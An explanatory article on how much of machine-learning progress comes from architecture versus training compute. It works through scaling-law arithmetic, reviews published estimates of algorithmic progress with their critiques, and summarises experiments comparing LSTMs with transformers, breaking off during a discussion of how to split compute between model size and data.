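# Architecture or scale: what drives machine-learning progress, and how rising training costs change the search for improvements

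## What is the dispute, and how can progress be divided between design and scale?

In machine learning, a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by an engineer. Most current systems are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Language models, which underlie chat assistants such as ChatGPT, are neural networks that predict text. Machine-learning systems have improved quickly since about 2012. Over that time, researchers changed the design of the networks and the methods for training them, while companies put far more computation and data into each one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold per year.

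People disagree about how much of machine learning's improvement came from design and how much came from scale. The answer bears on where to look for the next gains and whether a group without a very large budget can find them.

### The positions

The classic case for computation is Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay on 70 years of AI research. Sutton concluded that general methods which exploit computation are eventually the most effective, by a large margin. He reasoned that the cost of a unit of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, yet most researchers plan as if their computing power will stay fixed. If it did, building in human knowledge of the problem would be one of the few ways to do better. But massively more computation becomes available over slightly longer than a typical research project, which favours general methods. Sutton's argument is also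 partly about design. He advised building in "only the meta-methods" that can discover structure for themselves, which means preferring designs that can use more computation.

Sara Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, replies to Sutton directly. She grants that size is the least risky tool the field has, and that a bigger model is easier to fit into a company's quarterly planning than an untried technique. But smaller models often outperform bigger ones. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, scores below Llama-3 8B, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly released models, the average score of the best small models (13 billion parameters or fewer) rose from 38.59% to 77.15% in about two years. Hooker credits better data, later training stages and better architecture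 (the layout of the network), which together determine how much performance each unit of computation yields.

Hooker also proposes a reason why sheer size is wasteful. Training minimises average error, so even a small network learns frequent patterns early. Much of the benefit of extra size is better accuracy on rare cases, which are a small part of the data. She infers that the next large gain in efficiency will need an entirely different architecture. Her later paper, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, extends her case. According to Dubach's summary in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (2026), the paper's complaint is that researchers can reliably forecast only a model's error at predicting text, not what the model will be able to do.

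In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever divided recent progress into two periods. He described roughly 2012 to 2020 as an age of research, when people tinkered, and roughly 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, when companies enlarged a method they knew would work. He argued that the field was returning to research, "just with big computers", because the text available for training is finite and he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. Three days later he clarified on X that scaling would continue to produce improvements but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary*, 2025).

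The periods are a practitioner's rough outline and deserve limited weight. *Is AI progress slowing down?* quotes an earlier remark to Reuters in which Sutskever called the 2010s the age of scaling, but he later assigned those same years to research. He also runs a start-up, Safe Superintelligence, that he describes as an "age of research" company.

### What a training run consumes

A training run begins with a network whose parameters are random. A program feeds it text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program then adjusts each parameter slightly so that the network would give a higher probability to the actual next token. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

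Loss measures how bad a model's predictions are. For a language model, it is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. With natural logarithms, a loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% for the correct token, and a loss of 2 to about 14%.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the whole run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). As Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* explains, it depends both on the amount of data and on the number of parameters. A standard rule of thumb makes this exact enough for most purposes:

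C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 3 billion parameters trained on 55 billion tokens of text therefore needs 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (55 × 10⁹) = 9.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 10²¹. The rule leaves out the extra computation needed to relate tokens to one another across long passages. For networks that use only some of their parameters on each token, N should count only those.

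The rule also exposes a weakness in Hooker's comparisons. She compares models by parameter count, which is only one factor in training compute. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on ten times as much text as an 80-billion-parameter model takes the same compute to train. When a small model beats a large one, it may have had better design or better data, but it may also have had more compute than its size suggests. Her examples refute the claim that more parameters are always better, but they refute the claim that more compute is always better only to the extent that the losing model used more compute.

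### Scaling laws

Suppose a team settles on a recipe, meaning everything it chooses for a run except the data and the size: architecture, optimizer (the rule that adjusts the parameters), learning-rate schedule and other settings. It trains models of several sizes with that recipe and plots loss against compute. The points usually fall close to a curve of this form, which researchers call a scaling law:

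L = E + a·C^(−α)

L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute can remove because text is partly unpredictable. Gundlach and colleagues set it to 1.9 in their experiments. The remaining term is the reducible loss. The constant a sets how high it starts, and the exponent α sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows. Each training recipe has its own curve, so a new recipe can change a, α or both. A recipe also doesn't scale by itself. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a practitioner's post, cautions against the common view that scaling laws are almost trivial.

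Because the exponents are small, reducing loss takes large increases in compute. At α = 0.05, ten times more compute removes 11% of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times more compute. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* gives the same figure for a drop in loss from 6 to 3.

"Returns to scale are falling" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean that each further unit of compute improves results less than the one before, which the formula has always implied, or that results are worse than the known curve predicts. *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* proposes keeping the phrase for the second meaning. Hooker's separate complaint about forecasting is that loss may follow its curve while useful abilities follow no curve that anyone can specify in advance. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, call the claim that error falls as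 a power law of compute the weak scaling hypothesis, and think experiments can refute it. The strong hypothesis adds that new abilities appear unexpectedly as error falls. They think it is untestable because it doesn't predict exactly which abilities will appear or when. Hooker's complaint counts only against the strong version.

### Pricing a better design in compute

To compare design with scale, researchers need to measure both in the same unit. The usual choice is compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. If the old recipe reaches a certain loss with 10²¹ FLOP (the run worked out above) and a new recipe reaches the same loss with 2.5 × 10²⁰, the gain is 4. Practitioners call this a "compute multiplier". *Compute Multipliers* (2023) took the term from interviews with Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.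 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, multiplies the gain by the compute used to get "effective compute", so a 10²¹ FLOP run with a gain of 4 counts as 4 × 10²¹.

A single number can describe a new method's efficiency gain only if the gain is the same at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues therefore define the gain as a function of training compute, f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C.

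The difference is visible on a plot with compute on the horizontal axis and reducible loss on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales, where each step multiplies by ten. The scaling law becomes a falling straight line with slope −α, because log(L − E) = log(a) − α·log(C). A better recipe produces a second line, and the horizontal distance between the two is the compute-equivalent gain.

If the lines are parallel, that distance is constant and the improvement is scale-invariant. If the new line is steeper, the distance widens to the right and the improvement is scale-dependent. Suppose the old exponent is 0.06 and the new recipe has a gain of 4 at 10²¹ FLOP. If the new exponent is also 0.06, the gain is 4 at every scale. If it is 0.08, equating the two laws gives a gain that grows as C^(1 − 0.06/0.08), which is C^0.25.

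| Compute of the old-recipe run (FLOP) | Gain if the lines are parallel | Gain if the new line is steeper |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 4 | 0.4 |
| 10¹⁹ | 4 | 1.3 |
| 10²¹ | 4 | 4 |
| 10²³ | 4 | 13 |
| 10²⁵ | 4 | 40 |

At 10¹⁷ FLOP the steeper recipe has a gain below 1, meaning it is worse than the recipe it will later replace. A researcher with a small computer would have good reason to drop it. In these terms, Sutton's advice is to choose the steeper recipe even when it currently performs worse.

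A steeper line also means that measured progress can continue after invention stops. Suppose everyone has adopted the new recipe, nobody invents anything further, and compute per run keeps growing 4.1-fold a year. In the example, the new recipe's gain over the old one still grows by 60% a year, although progress measured against the new recipe is zero. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that the rate of algorithmic progress depends heavily on the algorithm one measures from. They report such a change of slope between the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, and the earlier networks it displaced.

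### One history, three questions

Arguments about design and scale often mix three questions: why the best model improved, why a fixed level of performance became cheaper, and what would have happened without a particular invention. The steeper recipe from the example shows how widely the answers can differ. Suppose a laboratory had the old recipe and 10²¹ FLOP at the start of a decade, and the new recipe and 10²⁵ FLOP at its end. If the irreducible loss is 1.9 and the first run's reducible loss is 1.0, the four combinations of recipe and compute give the following results.

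| | 10²¹ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Old recipe | 2.90 | 2.48 |
| New recipe | 2.80 | 2.33 |

The laboratory's best model went from 2.90 to 2.33, an improvement of 0.57. If the compute is added first, it accounts for 0.42, which leaves 0.15, or 26%, for the recipe. If the recipe is changed first, it accounts for only 0.10, or 18%. Scale accounts for most of the improvement in both cases, but neither order is the right one. The recipe helps a large run more than a small one, so part of the improvement comes from the combination, and the percentage split depends on how the analyst assigns that part.

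To reach a fixed performance level of 2.90, the old recipe needed 10²¹ FLOP and the new one needs a quarter of that. By this measure, the whole saving comes from design, because the FLOP count for a fixed level excludes the effects of bigger budgets and cheaper chips. The size of the saving depends on the level chosen, and at 2.48 it is fortyfold.

Improving the best model and reducing the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance can happen separately. Training an unchanged recipe with ten times more compute improves the best model but does not reduce the compute needed for any earlier level. Epoch AI notes that distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, lowers the compute needed for levels the field has already reached without making higher ones reachable. Better training data also lowers the compute needed for a given level, without any change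 in architecture. Hooker's leaderboard, with small models reaching scores that once took large ones, is mainly evidence about the compute needed for a fixed level. Sutskever was talking about what improves the best models, so both could be right.

Without the new recipe, the laboratory's 10²⁵ FLOP would have reached a loss of 2.48 instead of 2.33. Matching 2.33 with the old recipe would have taken about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 137 times what the laboratory had. (The factor of 40 in the earlier table is smaller because that comparison gives the 10²⁵ FLOP to the old recipe, whereas this one gives it to the new recipe.) By this measure the invention looks indispensable, although it was credited with only 18 to 26% of the best model's improvement. The factor of 137 assumes that nobody would have found a substitute in the meantime. Over a decade somebody might well have, in which case lacking the invention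 would only have delayed the field's progress.

Released models are a poor guide to such counterfactuals, because companies do not usually pay for full-scale training runs with methods they have abandoned. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Finding out what a version ten times larger would have achieved with the techniques of its day would require an experiment, because the answer can't be found in the public record.

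## How much of the gain do statistical studies of published models credit to compute?

Because experiments on that scale are so expensive, most estimates of progress come from published models. Researchers collect models with known training compute, release dates and test scores, then fit a scaling law with an extra term for the date. The date term accounts for the improvement that compute doesn't explain, which they convert into a compute-equivalent gain per year and call algorithmic progress.

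The label is generous. The remainder includes better architecture, but also better training data, better tuning and any error in the compute figures.

### From image classifiers to language models

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI set the precedent in 2020 with image models. They measured how little compute later designs needed to match AlexNet, the leading network of 2012 for sorting photographs into categories. By 2019 the compute needed had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months.

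Rates measured at a single reference level are unreliable. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* estimates that the pace can vary about tenfold with the level chosen. If the level is easy, an old design can reach it with modestly more compute, so later inventions look minor. If the level is modern, the old design might need an almost unlimited amount of compute, so inventions seem to explain nearly all of the gain. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2022) instead fitted one scaling law to many image models. They credited algorithms with 25–70% of the improvement and estimated a halving time of nine months.

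Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied the same approach to text. They gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with scores for predicting Wikipedia articles or the Penn Treebank, an older standard text collection. Their equation extends a scaling law that treats parameters (N) and training tokens (D) separately:

L = E + A / (N·e^(gt))^α + B / (D·e^(ht))^β

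Here t is time in years, and A, B, α and β are constants that set how loss falls with size and data. The added exponential terms make each parameter in a later model worth more than one in an earlier model, by a factor that grows at rate g, and each token worth more by a factor that grows at rate h. Since training compute is about 6ND, the two rates add, and the compute needed for a fixed loss halves every ln(2)/(g + h) years.

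Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of this equation by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of about 2.7-fold per year, which later writers usually round to three.

### Splitting the gain

Extended over 2014 to 2023, these estimates imply that better algorithms had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in compute, approximately. Actual training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period. Because the two gains multiply, it is natural to split them using logarithms. A million-fold is 6 orders of magnitude and 22,000-fold is 4.3, so compute's share is 6/(6 + 4.3), or 58%, which Ho and colleagues describe as slightly under two-thirds. The share depends little on the exact growth in compute, since ten-million-fold growth would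 raise it only to 62%.

The 22,000-fold saving is an extrapolation. Nothing in the dataset shows a saving of even 10,000-fold, partly because nobody trained 2014 designs with enormous amounts of compute.

Ho and colleagues also split up the improvement in the models' predictions using a Shapley decomposition, a method from game theory that averages what each factor adds over every possible order of adding them. In the laboratory example above, the new recipe accounted for 26% of the improvement when added last and 18% when added first, so its Shapley share would be 22%.

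The table gives some of their results. A recurrent network reads text one token at a time, and an LSTM is an improved recurrent network.

| Comparison | Larger models and more data | Better algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to transformer (2018) | 67% | 33% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |
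| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 95% | 5% |

Across all their comparisons, scale earned about 60–95% of the improvement and algorithms 5–40%. "Scale" here means parameters and data together.

The share of the gain credited to algorithms falls in the later comparisons, but the evidence doesn't show that algorithmic progress slowed. When Ho and colleagues split their data at various years from 2016 to 2020, they found slightly faster progress after each cut-off, though the difference was clear only for the 2017 split. The share probably fell because spending on compute accelerated. The post *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* reports that Anson Ho, the first author, does not consider the fall after the transformer's introduction to be robust.

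The same data put the transformer's compute-equivalent gain over the other architectures at roughly 7.2 (interval 3.3 to 46), or nearly two years of ordinary algorithmic progress. But the equation assumes that a transformer lowers loss by the same percentage at every size, so the analysis could hardly have detected an advantage that grows steeply with compute.

### Two objections to the eight-month figure

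The equation also assumes that every developer has equally good algorithms on a given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this assumption is false and can distort the result. Developers see how good their algorithms are, often in small experiments, before deciding how much compute and data to use. The unmeasured quality of their algorithms is therefore likely to be correlated with the amount of compute and data they use.

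The bias can go either way. If the best developers also use the most data, the fit attributes some of the effect of their skill to data and understates algorithmic progress. If better methods let the best developers use less data, the fit underestimates how much data helps and overstates algorithmic progress. Whitfill simulated this with the dataset sizes and dates from the original study and a true gain of 45% per year. The estimated gain was 16.5% when the correlation between skill and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The size of the bias depends on how much skill varies between developers, which Whitfill had to assume.

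One comparison suggests that Ho and colleagues' estimate overstates the rate of progress. Their fit gives an exponent on data (β in the equation) of about 0.04, while experiments that hold the recipe fixed give about 0.37. The estimated rate is inversely proportional to this exponent, so a value nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. If the whole estimate were off by that factor, the halving time would be six years rather than eight months.

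Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and part of the gap probably has a less damaging cause. Ho and colleagues generally left out the irreducible loss E because their data couldn't determine its value. Their exponent therefore describes total loss, which falls more slowly than reducible loss. In the laboratory example, reducible loss shrinks with an exponent of 0.06 and total loss with an exponent of only about 0.02. Leaving out E reduces the date term in much the same way, so the ratio between the date term and the exponent changes little. Ho and colleagues reported that including E left their halving times essentially unchanged.

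In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) also objects that the date term captures more than new inventions. He thinks most of the eight-month figure comes from the transformer's growing advantage at larger scales. Excluding the transformer and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data, he guesses that improvements to the core learning method since 2018 add up to less than tenfold, or about 30% per year.

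The data in the original study, by Ho and colleagues, fit both a steady stream of inventions and a few inventions whose value grows with scale. The researchers tried versions of their equation in which the exponents changed over time, and these predicted the held-out models almost as well as the preferred version.

Byrnes also warns against treating similar rates as confirmation of one another. He lists three:

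- Ho and colleagues' halving time of eight months for training compute.
- Dario Amodei's guess of a fourfold annual gain, which is a halving time of six months. Amodei includes running models more efficiently on the hardware. Byrnes suspects double counting: if a company buys more chips, loses efficiency and then recovers it, the recovery can count as algorithmic progress while the chips also count as more compute.
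- An estimate that the cost of running a model of fixed quality falls threefold per year after adjusting for cheaper hardware. Byrnes attributes most of that to distillation.

Byrnes gives the example of nanochat, a small language model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs about $73, against roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. This 600-fold saving implies that the cost halved every nine months, in apparent agreement with Ho and colleagues. But Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware could account for a factor of 6, better learning methods for 5, engineering for 2.5 and better data for 8. Those factors are guesses, and he says he has no experience of training language models. They still show that a similar overall saving can come from a very different mix of improvements.

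### Why the best models and the small models give different answers

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, avoid one of Whitfill's problems by letting efficiency differ between companies. They scored 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. They left out models trained to reason at length before answering.

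Their outcome is the log-odds of a model's score, ln(y/(1 − y)), where y is the score as a fraction after a correction for guessing. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has 1, and 88% has 2. The regression is:

log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period + company + remainder

Tenfold more compute therefore adds 0.79. The period term measures progress shared by the whole field, the company term measures lasting differences between developers, and the remainder is specific to the individual model. Dividing any of these terms by 0.79 converts it to orders of magnitude of compute. Shared progress between the first and last periods was 0.69, equivalent to 0.88 orders of magnitude of compute, or a 7.5-fold increase. Measured between the midpoints of those periods, this is about 3.5-fold per year, close to Ho and colleagues' rate.

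Differences between and within companies were larger. Microsoft's models used compute about 61 times more efficiently than those of small developers, and DeepSeek's used it 2.3 times more efficiently. Within the major companies, after adjusting for release period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times more compute-efficient than models at the 10th.

Mertens and colleagues then applied the same regression to the history of the highest-scoring model over time and to that of the smallest model scoring at least 15% from a major developer.

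| | Highest-scoring model | Smallest model scoring at least 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Models compared | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan UL2 to Minitron 4B |
| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 | 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 |
| Change in log-odds from compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| From shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| From the company | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| From the individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
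| Total change | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Shared progress contributes the same 0.7 in both columns, but the developers used compute differently. At the top they used about 5,000 times more of it, which far outweighs a 7.5-fold gain in efficiency. When the score has to stay roughly constant, technique gets credit for the whole saving, as in the laboratory example. Here the training run became 50-fold smaller.

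The headline finding that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier comes from splitting the scores of the two top models. Compute's share was 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. Compute's share of the variation among all 809 models is a different quantity, and it was only 32%. Company differences explained another 14%, and nearly half of the variation remained unexplained.

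The contrast between the two columns would probably hold with better data, but the 80–90% figure is much less certain. OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before Llama 2 70B, so Llama 2 was not the frontier model of its period. At the 4.1-fold annual growth cited earlier, compute would have risen about ninefold in the 19 months between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, not 5,000-fold. With a 7.5-fold gain from shared progress, compute would then account for only slightly more than half of the combined gain.

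The compute figures for the largest closed models are also uncertain. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4.5, so Mertens and colleagues used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai. The −1.3 in the table implies that GPT-4.5 was about 44 times less efficient, relative to its company's other models, than Llama 2 70B was relative to Meta's. An overestimate of GPT-4.5's compute would also produce a value this low.

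They repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect figures, which made DeepSeek-V3 the top model, and compute remained the largest contributor. But they put DeepSeek-V3's training at 10^25.8 FLOP, about 17 times Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁴ for a later version of the same model. The probable reason is that they multiplied tokens by all of the model's parameters, although it uses only some of them on each token. With Epoch's figure, compute rose about fivefold from Llama 2 70B instead of 80-fold. At the estimated slope, its contribution to the log-odds would drop from 1.5 to about 0.5. (Recounting every model of this type would change the slope too.)

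The slope depends on which models are included. Among the larger half of the major developers' models, tenfold more compute added only 0.47, while among the smaller half it added 1.10. With these slopes, the same conversion gives shared progress of about 51-fold for the larger models and 1.7-fold for the smaller ones, though each group has only 61 models. The 809 models are also not independent training runs. Most are fine-tuned variants, which were trained further after the main run, and 770 of the entries on the leaderboard that supplied most of the data trace back to 211 base models.

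The 50-fold saving doesn't include the compute used to train the larger model that Minitron 4B came from. Nvidia cut that model down and trained what remained to imitate the original.

### Newer and faster estimates

Ho and colleagues' 2024 study covered only the first stage of training and measured only how well models predict text. More recent estimates use tests of what models can do, and most are higher.

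Each such test is useful only for a short time, because it is too hard for earlier models and too easy for later ones. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 of them into one scale. They gave each model a capability and each test a difficulty, and assumed that a model's score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the test's difficulty, reaching 50% when the two are equal. Because the tests overlapped in the models they covered, the researchers could use 1,324 scores to place 179 models on the same scale. GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

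To get a rate of algorithmic progress from this scale, they needed to know how much capability extra compute adds when the recipe stays the same. They estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold per year, with a range of 2- to 50-fold depending on which family of models they used to measure the effect of compute. Two other methods gave estimates of 20-fold and 10-fold.

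The highest prominent estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI. Scher objected that the main estimate in the Rosetta Stone paper took its exchange rate from only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series, and preferred a simpler method. For each of a series of score thresholds, Scher drew a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that set a new record for reaching it with the least compute. The compute needed fell 16-fold per year on the median line, and about 60-fold per year on an average that gave more weight to the thresholds Scher trusted most.

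Scher measured catch-up, meaning how quickly others can reproduce a level of performance that someone has already reached. Followers can distill the leading model, copy published methods, and rely on knowing that the goal is possible.

The method is also sensitive to single models. At one threshold, xAI's Grok 3 set the starting point, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with far less compute. As a result, the estimated compute needed to reach that threshold fell about 30,000-fold per year. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, argued in the comments on Scher's post that the results depended on Grok 3 and one other inefficient model. Scher removed both and still got 16-fold for the median and 44-fold for the average. Shah withdrew the claim but maintained that a method with such scattered results is unreliable. Even so, the two gave similar figures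 when asked to forecast the fall in compute for one high score over the following year. Scher said 20-fold and Shah about 13-fold.

Benchmark targeting pushes all of these estimates upward. Developers train for popular tests, and test questions leak into training data, so newer models can improve more on the tests than on other work. Mertens and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this when they replaced MMLU-Pro with a test of difficult mathematics problems. Their estimate of shared progress rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold, and their estimate of the efficiency spread within companies rose from 41-fold to 186-fold. Some of the increase could be real progress in mathematics, which companies have good reason to train.

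Anson Ho collected the available estimates in a 2026 survey for Epoch AI. Their error bars range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold per year. His best guess, which includes later stages of training, was 10-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. As a check, he compared GPT-3 with the much later gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model trained with the same compute. The difference in their scores on a general knowledge test implies a gain of 2- to 5-fold per year.

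The split between compute and everything else depends heavily on these rates. If training compute grows 4.1-fold per year and efficiency improves G-fold per year, compute's share of the combined growth is ln(4.1)/(ln(4.1) + ln(G)).

| Source of the rate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024), slowed ninefold as Whitfill suggests | 1.1-fold | 92% |
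| Ho and colleagues (2024), eight-month halving | 2.8-fold | 58% |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress only | 3.5-fold | 53% |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main estimate | 6-fold | 44% |
| Anson Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | 10-fold | 38% |
| MIRI, median for catch-up | 16-fold | 34% |
| MIRI, weighted average for catch-up | 60-fold | 26% |

The catch-up rows are the least informative about the best models, because the leader does not get the savings that a follower gets from imitation. The assumption of steady compute growth can also fail. Ho observes that models improved in the year before his survey without much growth in training compute. In such a year, compute's share of the gain would be smaller than the table shows.

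## What happens when old and new architectures are trained side by side?

Published models differ in data, tuning and size, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of their design. Gundlach and colleagues instead trained old and new designs on the same web text and measured how much compute each needed to reach the same loss. They wanted to know which inventions accounted for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had inferred for 2012 to 2023.

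Most of the gain that could be accounted for came from replacing the LSTM architecture with the transformer. The size of that gain depends on how much compute a developer has.

### The LSTM and the transformer

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a passage one token at a time, updating a fixed-size list of numbers that serves as its memory. Learned controls set how much old information to keep and how much new information to add. Because the memory's size is fixed, details from early in a long passage tend to get lost. The network also can't process token 500 until it has finished token 499. AI chips get their speed from doing thousands of operations at once, so an LSTM leaves much of a chip idle.

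A transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for every token in the passage. For each token, an operation called attention scores how relevant every earlier token is, then blends their information in proportion to the scores. Token 3 can therefore influence token 500 directly. During training the whole passage is available from the start, so the chip can process all the tokens at once. However, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) explains that the computation attention requires grows with the square of the passage length.

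The difference in memory shows up in experiments. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained LSTMs and transformers on passages of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted early tokens as well as transformers of the same size but fell behind on later ones.

Compute-equivalent gain captures only part of the transformer's advantage. It is based on operations rather than hours, so it omits the time the transformer saves by keeping the chip busy. Gundlach and colleagues also used passages of only 128 tokens, which were too short to show much of the transformer's advantage in long-range memory. Both choices probably understate how valuable the transformer was in practice.

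### Small changes, and what they add up to

The researchers began with ablation experiments. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older or alternative one, and measured how much more compute the model then needed.

| Newer component | Older or alternative component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU activation (the non-linear step inside each layer) | GeLU | 1.17-fold |
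| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44-fold |
| Rescaling the numbers before each operation | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW optimizer | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67-fold |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Two other common schedules | Under 1.05-fold |

None of these gains reaches 2-fold, and multiplying them overstates their combined effect. The team built a "retro" transformer with four components reverted to approximate the 2017 design. The product of the separate gains implied that the modern transformer would be 3.55 times more efficient than the retro one, but the measured figure was 1.33. From the LSTM to the modern transformer, the product was 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9.

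Gundlach and colleagues suggest that components suit the system around them. A Model T engine might perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so testing it there would exaggerate how much engines had improved. However, the shortfall depends on the method. The team calculated the combined gains from lines fitted through models of several sizes. Using individual training curves instead raises the gain for the four reverted components from 1.33 to 2.7, much closer to the predicted 3.55, and lowers the gain for the LSTM comparison from 7.9 to 5.9.

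The models in these ablations were also very weak. The researchers compared them at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every altered version could reach. At that loss, a model typically assigns the correct token a probability of 0.5%.

### Why the gap widens

The next experiment trained each architecture at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs. The LSTM needed 7.9 times more compute than the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times more to reach 4.4. Extending the fitted lines to the compute typical of 2017, when the transformer appeared, gives a gain of about 77-fold. That is roughly ten times the 7.2-fold advantage that Ho and colleagues estimated from published models, but their equation could hardly have detected an advantage of this kind.

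The fitted laws for reducible loss (with the irreducible loss set at 1.9) show why the gap widens:

- LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)
- Retro transformer: 74.9 × C^(−0.089)
- Modern transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

Write the old law as a·C^(−α) and the new one as b·K^(−β), where C and K are the amounts of compute each needs to reach the same loss. Setting them equal gives

K = (b/a)^(1/β) × C^(α/β)

The gain is C/K, so

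gain = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

As in the earlier example, the gain is constant if α equals β and grows with compute if β is larger. For the LSTM and the modern transformer, α/β is 0.067/0.093, or 0.72, so the gain grows as C^0.28. Every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the gain by 1.9.

| Compute of the LSTM run (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Transformer compute for the same loss (FLOP) | Gain |
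|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 3.36 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 7 |
| 10¹⁸ | 2.47 | 3.9 × 10¹⁶ | 26 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.81 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 94 |
| 10²² | 1.33 | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ | 340 |

The first two rows are close to the measured 7.9 and 29, and rounding in the published exponents could explain the difference. The last two rows are extrapolations.

The gain also depends on which run's compute is held fixed. The table fixes the LSTM's compute. If the transformer's compute is fixed instead, the gain grows as C^(β/α − 1), or C^0.39, because the matching LSTM run is much larger and the gap widens with compute. A transformer trained with 10²² FLOP would match an LSTM trained with about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a gain of more than 3,000 rather than 340.

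The slopes for the retro and modern transformers are almost the same, 0.089 and 0.093, and Gundlach and colleagues treat the improvements since 2017 as scale-invariant. This is a reasonable interpretation over the range they tested, but over seven orders of magnitude, even a difference of 0.004 would double the gain.

### Splitting compute between size and data

The other scale-dependent improvement they identified was a better rule for allocating compute. Since C ≈ 6ND, a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more.

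Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that most extra compute should go into model size, with the best number of parameters growing as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. With ten times more compute, the model should be about 5.4 times larger and trained on only 1.9 times more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, or roughly 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute.

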